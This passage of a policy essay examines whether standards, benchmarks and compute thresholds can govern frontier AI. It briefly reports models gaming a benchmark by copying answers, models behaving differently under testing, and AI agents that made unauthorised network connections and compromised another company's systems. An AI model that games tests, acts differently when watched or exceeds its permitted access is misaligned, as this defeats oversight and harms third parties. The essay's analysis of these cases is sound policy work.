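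The interviewees generally respected bodies such as ISO for their procedures and reputation, but they described four challenges. The first was that few organisations used the existing AI standards, partly because industry groups and government institutes were publishing overlapping documents. Certification was a weak incentive to adopt them, since developers change their models so often that a certificate might soon lose its value.

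Disagreements about values were harder to settle in a technical committee. American employers use a "four-fifths rule", which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. If a company hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold. One interviewee said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. An existing ISO/IEC report avoids the question of what is fair by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy.

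The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI had 45 participating countries and 25 observers, but charities, small companies and poorer countries struggled with the cost of taking part. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some large technology companies placed experts on several national committees, which is effective where each country has one vote. OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent.

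The last challenge combined speed with complexity. Older methods of correcting bias were designed for systems that classify people or things, and they don't transfer easily to a model that writes text for thousands of purposes. Efforts to include more people also slowed the work, because newcomers reopened points the committee had almost agreed on.

Roberts and Ziosi recommend dividing the work between traditional standards bodies and faster partners. The traditional bodies would handle "trailing-edge" matters, where good practice is well established, mostly through process and management standards. Partners such as government AI safety institutes and the industry consortium MLCommons would write the "leading-edge" specifications for things like testing methods and revise them often. Roberts and Ziosi reject replacing the traditional bodies with faster ones, as happened with the internet,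 because companies gain from rules that let their products connect but have less reason to agree on strict rules that mainly protect other people. They also doubt that ISO's fast-track procedures would help enough, since these reduce scrutiny and are still slow compared with AI development.

The fairness study was not intended to generalise to every area, but its findings about slow procedures, costs and national votes describe how committees work, so they should apply equally to a standard on biological weapons. The finding about values transfers less well, because countries disagree about fair hiring far more than about whether a chatbot should help someone make nerve gas, though they may well disagree about how much risk of that to accept. On the state of knowledge, fairness probably makes standards look better than they would elsewhere, because biased decisions, unlike AI catastrophes,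 are common enough to count. The study also records what experts believe and does not compare developers that follow standards with developers that don't. It is therefore good evidence that ISO would be late with a standard on catastrophic risk, but weak evidence about what that standard would achieve.

The proposed division would solve the problem of slow standard-setting, but it would not compel developers to comply. An unwilling developer could ignore a specification from MLCommons as easily as one from ISO. Legislators could make such specifications binding, but that would give legal force to documents from bodies that move quickly partly because they lack ISO's rounds of comment and voting.

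### Measuring capability and control

Coding ought to be among the easier abilities to measure, because a tester can run the code and see whether it works. SWE-bench Verified was a serious attempt to measure it, using 500 problems drawn from real faults in 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model received the project's code and a description of the fault, and it passed if its repair satisfied hidden tests. Three experts independently reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate problems before OpenAI selected the 500.

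OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 re-examined problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description, so a correct repair would fail. The roughly 82 flawed problems made up 16% of the full set, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

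Models had also seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of problems or their official solutions from memory. This raised scores while the faulty tests lowered them, and nobody knew the size of either effect. The faulty tests are the more worrying error for a safety limit because they make a model look less capable than it is.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation on 8 July after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken, some because they rejected correct work and others because they accepted incomplete work. Even when the tests are sound, code can pass them without being good enough for a project to accept. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's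 tests. The maintainers would not have accepted many of them.

Safety tests are less reliable, because a tester cannot run an answer to see whether it is harmful. The answer has to be judged, usually by another model. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared five benchmarks that all derive their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. The study put every benchmark's questions to 13 open models and scored each answer with all five benchmarks' methods. On one set of questions, one method rated 97% of the answers unsafe and another rated 12% of the same answers unsafe. The 97% came from a crude method that flagged almost anything resembling an answer, but without it the figures still ranged from 12% to 45%. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks under every method, but one model in the middle moved nine places. The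 models were fairly small, so the results are better evidence about the tests than about frontier models.

Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the kind of harm. If benchmarks measure what their names suggest, two benchmarks for the same harm should rank models more similarly than one benchmark does across different harms. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that this held in only four of ten categories. Fraud and adult content did well on this test, while privacy, political campaigning and hate did badly.

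A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models through 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety, and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. One measure from BBQ, a well-known bias test, produced rankings closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. That measure is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

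Tests may also fail to predict what happens outside them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review from January 2026, found that 68% of the benchmarks it surveyed used single exchanges, which reveal little about an agent that works for hours with tools. Two biology studies from February 2026 suggest how large the gap between test and reality can be. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reported a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where participants who used the models more did not perform better. It concluded that strong results on knowledge tests may overstate how much models help with laboratory work. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but finding out would require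 repeating the trial.

Controllability is harder to measure than either. Testers can count how often an agent stops when told to, but no number of successes rules out the failure people fear, which is that the agent will carry on in a situation the testers didn't think of.

A defender of standards can reply that people can standardize a measurement before they fully understand what it measures. Early thermometers disagreed too, until their makers settled on fixed points such as the freezing and boiling of water, well before physicists understood heat. A common scoring method would likewise remove most of the gap between 12% and 97%. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that methods with strict thresholds and explicit instructions varied less from one set of questions to another.

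That is a good argument for standardising test methods now, at least for concrete harms such as fraud. It doesn't justify limits on dangerous capability, because a standard test can give repeatable results and still miss the same danger every time. Thermometer makers could check their instruments against boiling water, but the nearest equivalent for biological risk is a large trial with human volunteers. Such a trial takes months, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time it ends.

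### One rule for different developers

Mueller and Yoo expect most testing standards to be specific to an application, because a self-driving car and a system that diagnoses disease need completely different tests. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies differ too, since frontier AI is the main product of Anthropic and OpenAI but one of many at Google, Microsoft and Meta. They add that little guidance exists on how to assign responsibility for risk in such different organisations.

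This premise is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. Only a few companies train them, using similar methods and chips, and weight theft poses much the same problem for all of them. Standards can also have tiers. The main difficulty is that a model's danger depends partly on how it is released and safeguarded. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and one offers its model through a monitored service while the other publishes the weights. A single limit on capability would either needlessly block the monitored model or be too loose for the open-weight one.

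A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. A developer might claim that its model will not help a novice make a pathogen, either because the model lacks the ability or because filters block the relevant requests. It would then support the argument it chose with test results and answer likely objections. Britain required safety cases from offshore oil operators after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An operator must persuade the regulator to accept its case before it can run the installation, so unresolved doubts count against the operator.

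Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway and treated the work as paperwork. A frontier developer writing a safety case for its own model would be tempted to do the same, with more money at stake. It would also rely on the tests described above, and OpenAI itself warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

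A uniform standard is compatible with safety cases because it can specify what every case must contain and who reviews it, while leaving each developer to make its own argument. Whether this restrains developers depends on the reviewer's power to block a release, and none of the three American state laws requires an official's approval before release.

### Adapting to the test

SWE-Bench Pro took its tasks from the histories of real software projects. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped the benchmark in June 2026 because some models had copied the correct repair from a project's records instead of working it out. After the firm replaced it with a different test, the score of OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8. This can happen even when a company is honest, because training rewards a model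 for passing, and copying the answer is a way to pass. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review for the European Commission's research centre that listed gaming as one of nine systemic problems with AI benchmarks.

Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, a problem noted in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

Older industries have faced this problem when companies cheated deliberately. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and to limit pollution properly only during them. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, and the European Union later added road tests to its approval procedure. AI testers can similarly keep questions secret, replace them often and check how models behave in ordinary use. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately.

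A standard that contains its tests cannot keep them secret, because anyone can buy and read it. Exam boards solve this problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the questions secret. Similarly, a standard could specify how to write, administer and retire tests while an independent body held the tests. Adaptation to known tests is therefore a strong objection to any standard that publishes its tests, and a reason to fund an independent examiner.

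### Private standards as a second-best choice

Mueller and Yoo think critics should compare voluntary private standards with government regulation as it really works, because no arrangement could be democratic, expert, fast and cheap to enforce all at once. They argue that private bodies have better access to expertise, can respond sooner and can work across borders. Rival standards can also compete, as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth once did to connect devices to local networks. Governments have a poor record of choosing technical standards. In the 1990s the United States promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given law enforcement access to encrypted communications, but dropped it within a few years, after a researcher found serious security flaws. European officials spent over a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each AI system would have a specific purpose, and had to rework it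 when ChatGPT appeared.

Their comparison weakens the five-premise argument as a case for regulation, because officials also lack settled knowledge and valid tests and may be slower than a committee of engineers. However, Mueller and Yoo reject government performance targets because, they say, AI's risks are hard to measure simply, and a private committee would face the same problem if it wanted to set a limit.

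They concede that companies may ignore standards that cost money and bring no immediate benefit. A laptop maker that ignored Wi-Fi would lose customers, but a developer that ignored a standard on biological risk might lose nothing. They mainly answer that companies will adopt serious standards to avoid harsher regulation, with lawsuits and public anger adding to the pressure. This is plausible, but it makes private standards, the second-best choice, depend on a government that is able and willing to regulate. Where companies think the threat of regulation is empty, they have much less reason to adopt the standards.

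### Careful and careless developers

Another complaint is that standards burden careful developers and leave careless ones alone. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung would expect the opposite. They argue that standards turn scattered good practice into precise instructions, which are easier for others to copy, and that an established standard sets a minimum against which outsiders can judge any developer. A commenter on their essay, who had written an earlier report on the subject, agreed that standards raise the minimum but thought they rarely influence the leading developers, where good practice originates.

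Both views can be right, because some developers are careless through inexperience and others by choice. Let *c* be the extra cost of following a standard, *b* the benefit in reputation and sales, *q* the chance that someone catches a violation and *F* the penalty. A developer that cares only about money complies when *c* < *b* + *qF*. A careful developer already runs the tests, so its *c* is mostly paperwork, while a careless developer's *c* includes the tests, the delay and perhaps a cancelled release. The complaint is correct when the standard is voluntary, because *F* is then zero, and the careful developer signs up while the careless one stays out and gains time.

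A binding standard can reverse this, because the developer with the most to change pays the most, but only if the penalty is large enough. If a delay would cost a company $10 million, a single $1 million fine would not change its decision, even if it were certain to be caught, and that is the maximum for one violation in California. Standards can still help a newer company that wants to be careful but doesn't know how. Such companies matter because those a few months behind the frontier will soon have models as capable as today's frontier models.

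### Which premises survive

The premises have very different force against different kinds of standard.

| Premise | Process standards | Test methods | Limits on dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is unsettled | Weak; companies know how to assign duties and secure systems | Strong, except for some concrete harms | Strong |
| Technology outpaces revision | Weak | Strong if the standard names a particular test | Strong if the limit is a score on a particular test |
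| No validated measure exists | Weak | Strong, except for some concrete harms | Strong |
| Developers, models and uses differ | Weak, though the text has to be general | Moderate | Strong where safeguards differ |
| Companies and models adapt | Strong; a company can produce paperwork | Strong for published tests, weaker for secret ones | Strong |

The lack of a validated measure is the hardest of these problems to solve. Faster committees would help standards keep up with the technology, and secret test questions would make gaming harder, but ISO, MLCommons or a government agency would still need a valid test before setting a defensible limit. The argument therefore holds against such limits, the one kind of standard that would directly stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, but not against standards for security, record-keeping and risk management. Those can bind a reluctant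 developer if someone with access checks the work and can punish violations. Legislators who want a numerical threshold anyway have turned to training compute.

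## Training compute as a uniform threshold

A compute threshold is one of the simplest uniform rules proposed for frontier AI. A developer owes certain duties if training its model takes more than a set number of operations, and otherwise owes none of them, whatever the model can do. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, introduced the figure of 10²⁶ operations into American policy, and California, New York and Illinois now use it. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

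### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the figure before training starts. For each token the model reads, every parameter (another word for a weight) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more operations. That makes six per parameter per token, so

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and N then counts only these active ones.

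Training a model with 4×10¹¹ active parameters on 3×10¹³ tokens takes about 6 × (4×10¹¹) × (3×10¹³) = 7.2×10²⁵ operations. This is about seven times the European threshold but less than three-quarters of the Californian one. A model of the same size would need about 4.2×10¹³ training tokens to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The hardware gives a second estimate. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If 25,000 of them run for 100 days at 40% of that speed, they perform about 8.6×10²⁵ operations. An inspector with access to the company's records could compare the two estimates.

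### Why legislators chose compute

SB 53 lists criteria for California's Department of Technology to consider in its annual review of the law's definitions. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, these include how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two. A capability test cannot give an early answer, because a model needs some training before it can be tested.

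Compute also correlates with capability, since a model's average prediction error tends to fall smoothly as training compute increases. A high threshold spares small organisations without needing a list of exemptions. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 100-day run above would cost $120 million, which is more than universities and most start-ups can afford.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the expert report behind the state's "trust but verify" approach, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". It advised policymakers to be ready to replace the metric itself as well as the threshold value.

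### How the proxy drifts

The correlation between training compute and capability is strongest among models built with similar methods, and the methods keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a capability that requires C₀ operations today will require C₀/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to a given level of capability at only one moment.

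The estimate of *g* makes a great difference. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower rate, a doubling every 16 months, or growth by a factor of about 1.7 per year.

| Years since a capability cost 10²⁶ operations | Cost if efficiency grows sixfold a year | Cost if efficiency doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7×10²⁵ | 5.9×10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8×10²⁴ | 3.5×10²⁵ |
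| 3 | 4.6×10²³ | 2.1×10²⁵ |

The training compute needed for a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations falls below even the European threshold in about 15 months at the faster rate and in more than four years at the slower rate.

Neither column is a forecast for every developer. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and fourfold at 10²⁵. A small company may therefore get less from the leaders' methods than the sixfold figure suggests.

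Thresholds can also come to cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives this trend as a reason for the annual review. Some of those companies will use the operations inefficiently and produce unremarkable models that still exceed the threshold.

### What counts as training

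Developers can raise a model's capability without a longer first training run, and the laws treat the other methods differently. SB 53 counts the compute used for the original run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A recital in the EU AI Act includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

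| Computation | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning before release | Yes | Yes |
| Running another model to produce training data | No mention | Yes |
| Training that other model | No mention | No mention |
| Answering users' requests | No | No |

Compute used for reinforcement learning counts under both laws, but reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability without a better starting model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than its o3 model in pretraining but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

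The example model's training compute is 2.8×10²⁵ operations below California's threshold. Reinforcement learning would use about 2N operations per token to generate the model's attempts and 6N to train on them, where N is the number of parameters, so crossing the threshold would take nearly nine trillion tokens of attempts. Far less reinforcement learning might already change what the model can do.

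Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher", is a bigger gap. If the example model, as teacher, writes 10¹² tokens and a student with a tenth of its active parameters learns from them, generating the text takes 8×10²³ operations and training the student takes 2.4×10²³. Even on the European count, which adds the two, the student's total is about 10²⁴. That is well below both thresholds, although the student may have much of the capability of a teacher trained with 7.2×10²⁵ operations. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the bill it first passed in 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

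On a plain reading of California's definitions, a company can turn someone else's model into a frontier model without anyone owing a frontier developer's duties. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that took 9×10²⁵ operations to train and adds 2×10²⁵ of its own. The total passes 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold, and this company has not. The drafters probably wanted to protect small firms that make modest changes to a large model, and the wording also does that.

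Training-compute thresholds do not count the computation a model uses when it runs. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts and a program can recognise a correct answer, at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed 88% of the time, with no further training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that repeated sampling and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations do what would otherwise take 10²⁶, though these figures are illustrative rather than measured. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful for a first screening but cannot govern a model once it is in use.

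### Claude models below the line

In December 2026 Anthropic supplied direct evidence of the drift. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, presents data on how its models had improved in pretraining. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan stated that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records, and he credited rapid algorithmic progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. It therefore covers the main items that SB 53 counts.

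Anthropic itself almost certainly remains covered. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the compute threshold, and "most" implies that some Claude models exceeded it. Anthropic's revenue is also far above the $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer.

The duties, however, mostly apply to frontier models. As the National Law Review explains, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The safety framework, the summaries of risk from internal use and the definition of a critical safety incident also refer to frontier models. A Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations therefore falls outside these duties, even if it is among the most capable in the world. Anthropic may still publish the same information under its own policy, but SB 53 would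 not require it. A rival that used equally efficient methods and never started a training run above that threshold would have no duties under SB 53, however high its revenue.

New York's RAISE Act has the same compute and revenue thresholds, so under those thresholds the same gap will exist there from 1 January 2027. The European threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ operations, so a model can use much less than 10²⁶ and still exceed it, as the example model does.

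It is still unclear which models are below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Kaplan's wording is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded it. He had earlier estimated 3×10²⁶ operations for the Opus 4 series and now guesses that several of those models used under 10²⁶. If a well-informed outsider can be wrong by a factor of three or more, outsiders can't enforce the threshold without access to company records.

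Whether a model is covered also depends on which compute is counted. Under SB 53, if a model continues the training of an older one, its total includes the older model's training compute, so a developer that counted only the new stage would report too little. The law doesn't settle whether to count the compute a teacher model used to generate training data. For a model at 9.5×10²⁵ operations, just below the 10²⁶ threshold, counting it could bring the model under the law.

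### Governance misspecification

Governance misspecification occurs when a rule's proxy no longer tracks the rule's purpose. It resembles reward misspecification in machine learning, where a system pursues the score its designers specified instead of what they wanted. It can happen even if nobody cheats. Anthropic, for example, would want to train models with fewer operations even without a compute threshold, because operations cost money.

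The purpose of compute thresholds is also ambiguous. SB 53's review clause directs the Department to keep the definition on models "at the frontier", which is a relative standard. But the law's concern is catastrophic risk, which a California State Assembly analysis summarises as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, an absolute standard. If the leading developers were training with 10²⁷ operations in two years' time, a threshold meant to single them out should rise. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model as dangerous as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today would by then need only 3×10²⁴, so a threshold meant to catch dangerous models should fall. No single number can do both, so legislators who want to repair the threshold first have to choose which aim it serves.

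### Changing the number

According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AB 1, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would lower SB 53's threshold to 10²⁵. This would bring the example model, and probably most of the Claude models Kaplan described, back under the law. If progress is sixfold a year, though, the lower threshold would offset only about 15 months of it.

It would also cover more companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the same figure when it appeared in a draft federal bill written by Anthropic, saying that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He puts leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise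 Costs* (2026). Kaplan's statement undercuts that comparison, since several record-setting models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The concern that the threshold could raise costs is more reasonable, but a legislature can address it by exempting companies with low revenue, as SB 53 does for its heaviest duties.

An indexed threshold would fall every year by formula, but the rate is hard to choose. After three years, a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ operations would be 4.6×10²³ on the sixfold estimate and 2.1×10²⁵ on the slower one, which is about 45 times higher. The lower figure is not far above the 3×10²³ operations that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Such a rule would eventually cover many harmless models, including inefficient ones that nobody would call frontier.

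Legislators could instead let an agency update the compute threshold. The AI Act already gives the Commission this power and lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to use it. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue that it poses none. In California, a July 2025 State Assembly analysis described a version of SB 53 that would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by rulemaking. The legislature removed that power before passing the bill and left the Department of Technology to make recommendations. SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

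If efficiency improves sixfold a year and a law takes effect 18 months after the evidence it is based on, its threshold will already be about 15 times too high. An agency can act sooner than a legislature, but it depends on developers for data about efficiency, and a company that would rather not be covered has little reason to volunteer that data. A government friendlier to developers can also use the agency's power to raise the threshold.

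### Measuring capability instead

A capability threshold would apply duties to any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, however its developer trained it. This would remove the drift but bring back the measurement problem that defeats performance standards. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A developer that wants to avoid the duties also has an incentive to run weak tests.

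Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so a limit based on it should go out of date more slowly than one based on a count of operations. But pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which is where the Sonnet models made their gains, and companies measure it on different text. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, with safety risks of its own. He would place independent evaluators inside the companies and combine tests of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building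 its successors.

Composite indices try to make capability into one usable number. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* merges many benchmarks into a single scale. The method, which the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe, comes from educational testing. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then finds the values that best fit the known results:

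expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an illustrative slope of 0.1, a model rated 150 on the index would score 73% and a model rated 130 would score 27%. Not every model has to take every test, and Epoch can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. An index can therefore remain useful after any single benchmark becomes too easy, unlike a standard tied to SWE-bench Verified.

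Because the index is an average, a model with unusual skill in virology and mediocre results elsewhere would get a modest score, which would hide the ability a legislator fears. The score also depends on who computes it. Anthropic adapted the index for internal use with its own benchmarks, and according to the notes in *Epoch AI*, the resulting scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A law that set a limit at 150 would have to specify which version of the index it meant and pay someone independent to run the tests.

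### Covering the company

The remaining way to fix the threshold is to base it on the developer's size and apply duties to everything the developer builds. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. A developer spending that much would still meet a size threshold even if it trained its models efficiently. A threshold based on company size can also cover internal experiments and agents, which a test of one finished model tends to miss.

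SB 53's revenue threshold applies only to companies that have already passed its compute threshold. A proposed ballot measure, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue and staff numbers alongside compute.

Another bill of December 2026, California's SB 27, would impose its strictest limits on developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model using more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, so their criticisms carry extra weight. They point out that only spending on models above 10²⁵ operations counts towards the $1 billion, and that the limits exempt smaller models. A company could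 therefore shift its research to models just below the threshold, and training compute would again determine what the limits cover. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

Even without that flaw, spending, like compute, is only a proxy for danger. A rich company may build nothing dangerous, and a small one may distil or steal a model that cost someone else billions. Companies can also shift research spending to affiliates or outside firms. Still, auditors already check company accounts, and a developer would find it very hard to stay at the frontier while spending little. The more defensible design uses spending to decide which companies must open their records, keeps a low compute threshold to alert officials to newcomers, and bases the duties for each model on tests of what it can do.

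## Researcher ethics and collective restraint

The people who train a model, test it and read its logs can notice that something is wrong without a statutory definition, even if the model falls below every compute threshold. They can also act during training, on a danger that no legislator has thought of. It is less clear whether they can stop a company that wants to continue. Physicists and biologists have tried to restrain their own fields several times since 1939, with mixed results.

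### Conscience, codes, publication norms and moratoriums

A researcher acting on personal conscience refuses to do work that he or she thinks is wrong. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to having one. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds, and the others went on to finish the bomb.

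A professional code with sanctions is a set of rules that a profession enforces against its own members. It has force where the profession controls who may do the work.

Publication norms govern what researchers reveal. A journal may decline a paper or ask for details to be removed, but the researcher can comply and still continue the experiment. Under a collective moratorium, researchers agree to stop a defined kind of experiment, usually until a set date or until they have settled on safeguards. Its advantage over individual conscience is that, if everyone joins, nobody falls behind a rival by stopping.

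### No licence to lose

In Britain, doctors must be registered with the General Medical Council to practise. In 2010 the Council struck off Andrew Wakefield, whose discredited research had linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. After that, no hospital could lawfully employ him as a doctor.

A licence also helps a doctor refuse a hospital manager's dangerous request. She can answer that complying would end her career, and the manager will have trouble finding a replacement because every other doctor faces the same risk.

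AI researchers have no such protection. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has a code of ethics and can expel members who break it, but nobody needs to be a member to train a model. Attempts to license programmers have attracted little interest. The American council that sets engineers' licensing exams introduced one for software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

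Medical licensing exams test an established body of knowledge, and the law reserves certain acts, such as prescribing, for those who pass. Frontier developers hire physicists, mathematicians and self-taught programmers, and no law reserves any part of the work for qualified people. Legislators could reserve one act, such as approving a large training run, but they would have to define which runs count as large.

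A code without sanctions has to work by persuasion. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether it does in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 11 short ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the ACM code. There was no observable difference between this group's answers and those of a control group.

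The experiment could have missed a small effect. With 168 people split evenly, the margin of error on a single yes-or-no choice is about 15 percentage points. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, and nobody stood to lose anything by ignoring the code. The result is therefore good evidence that reading a code has little effect, but it is not evidence about codes that a professional body enforces.

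### The argument from refusal

Researchers might restrain frontier AI even without a licensing body. The argument has four premises:

1. Researchers see dangers before anyone else does.
2. They are few and hard to replace.
3. They can coordinate.
4. If they refuse, the work stops.

If all four hold, researchers have something close to a veto. The first three would at least give them a strong bargaining position.

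### Who sees the danger first

The history of genetic engineering supports the first premise well. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford proposed inserting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts how other scientists warned about such work. In 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a moratorium until researchers understood the hazards better. This was the first voluntary halt in molecular biology.

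Researchers appear to have kept to the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975, about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to end it. They recommended that work resume behind physical barriers and with organisms unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made these recommendations conditions of its grants in 1976.

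Biologists warned about mirror life well before anyone could create it. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had previously worked towards mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They called on researchers not to create one, and on funders not to pay for the attempt, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so the call hasn't yet tested whether researchers would abandon a nearly finished experiment.

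Engineers close to the work can still misread the signs that would give them a reason to refuse it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, by which time the agents had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

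Researchers can also see a danger and keep quiet. Several American scientists knew that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, intended to edit the genes of human embryos and start a pregnancy. Some advised against it, but none made the plan public.

### Small groups and rivals

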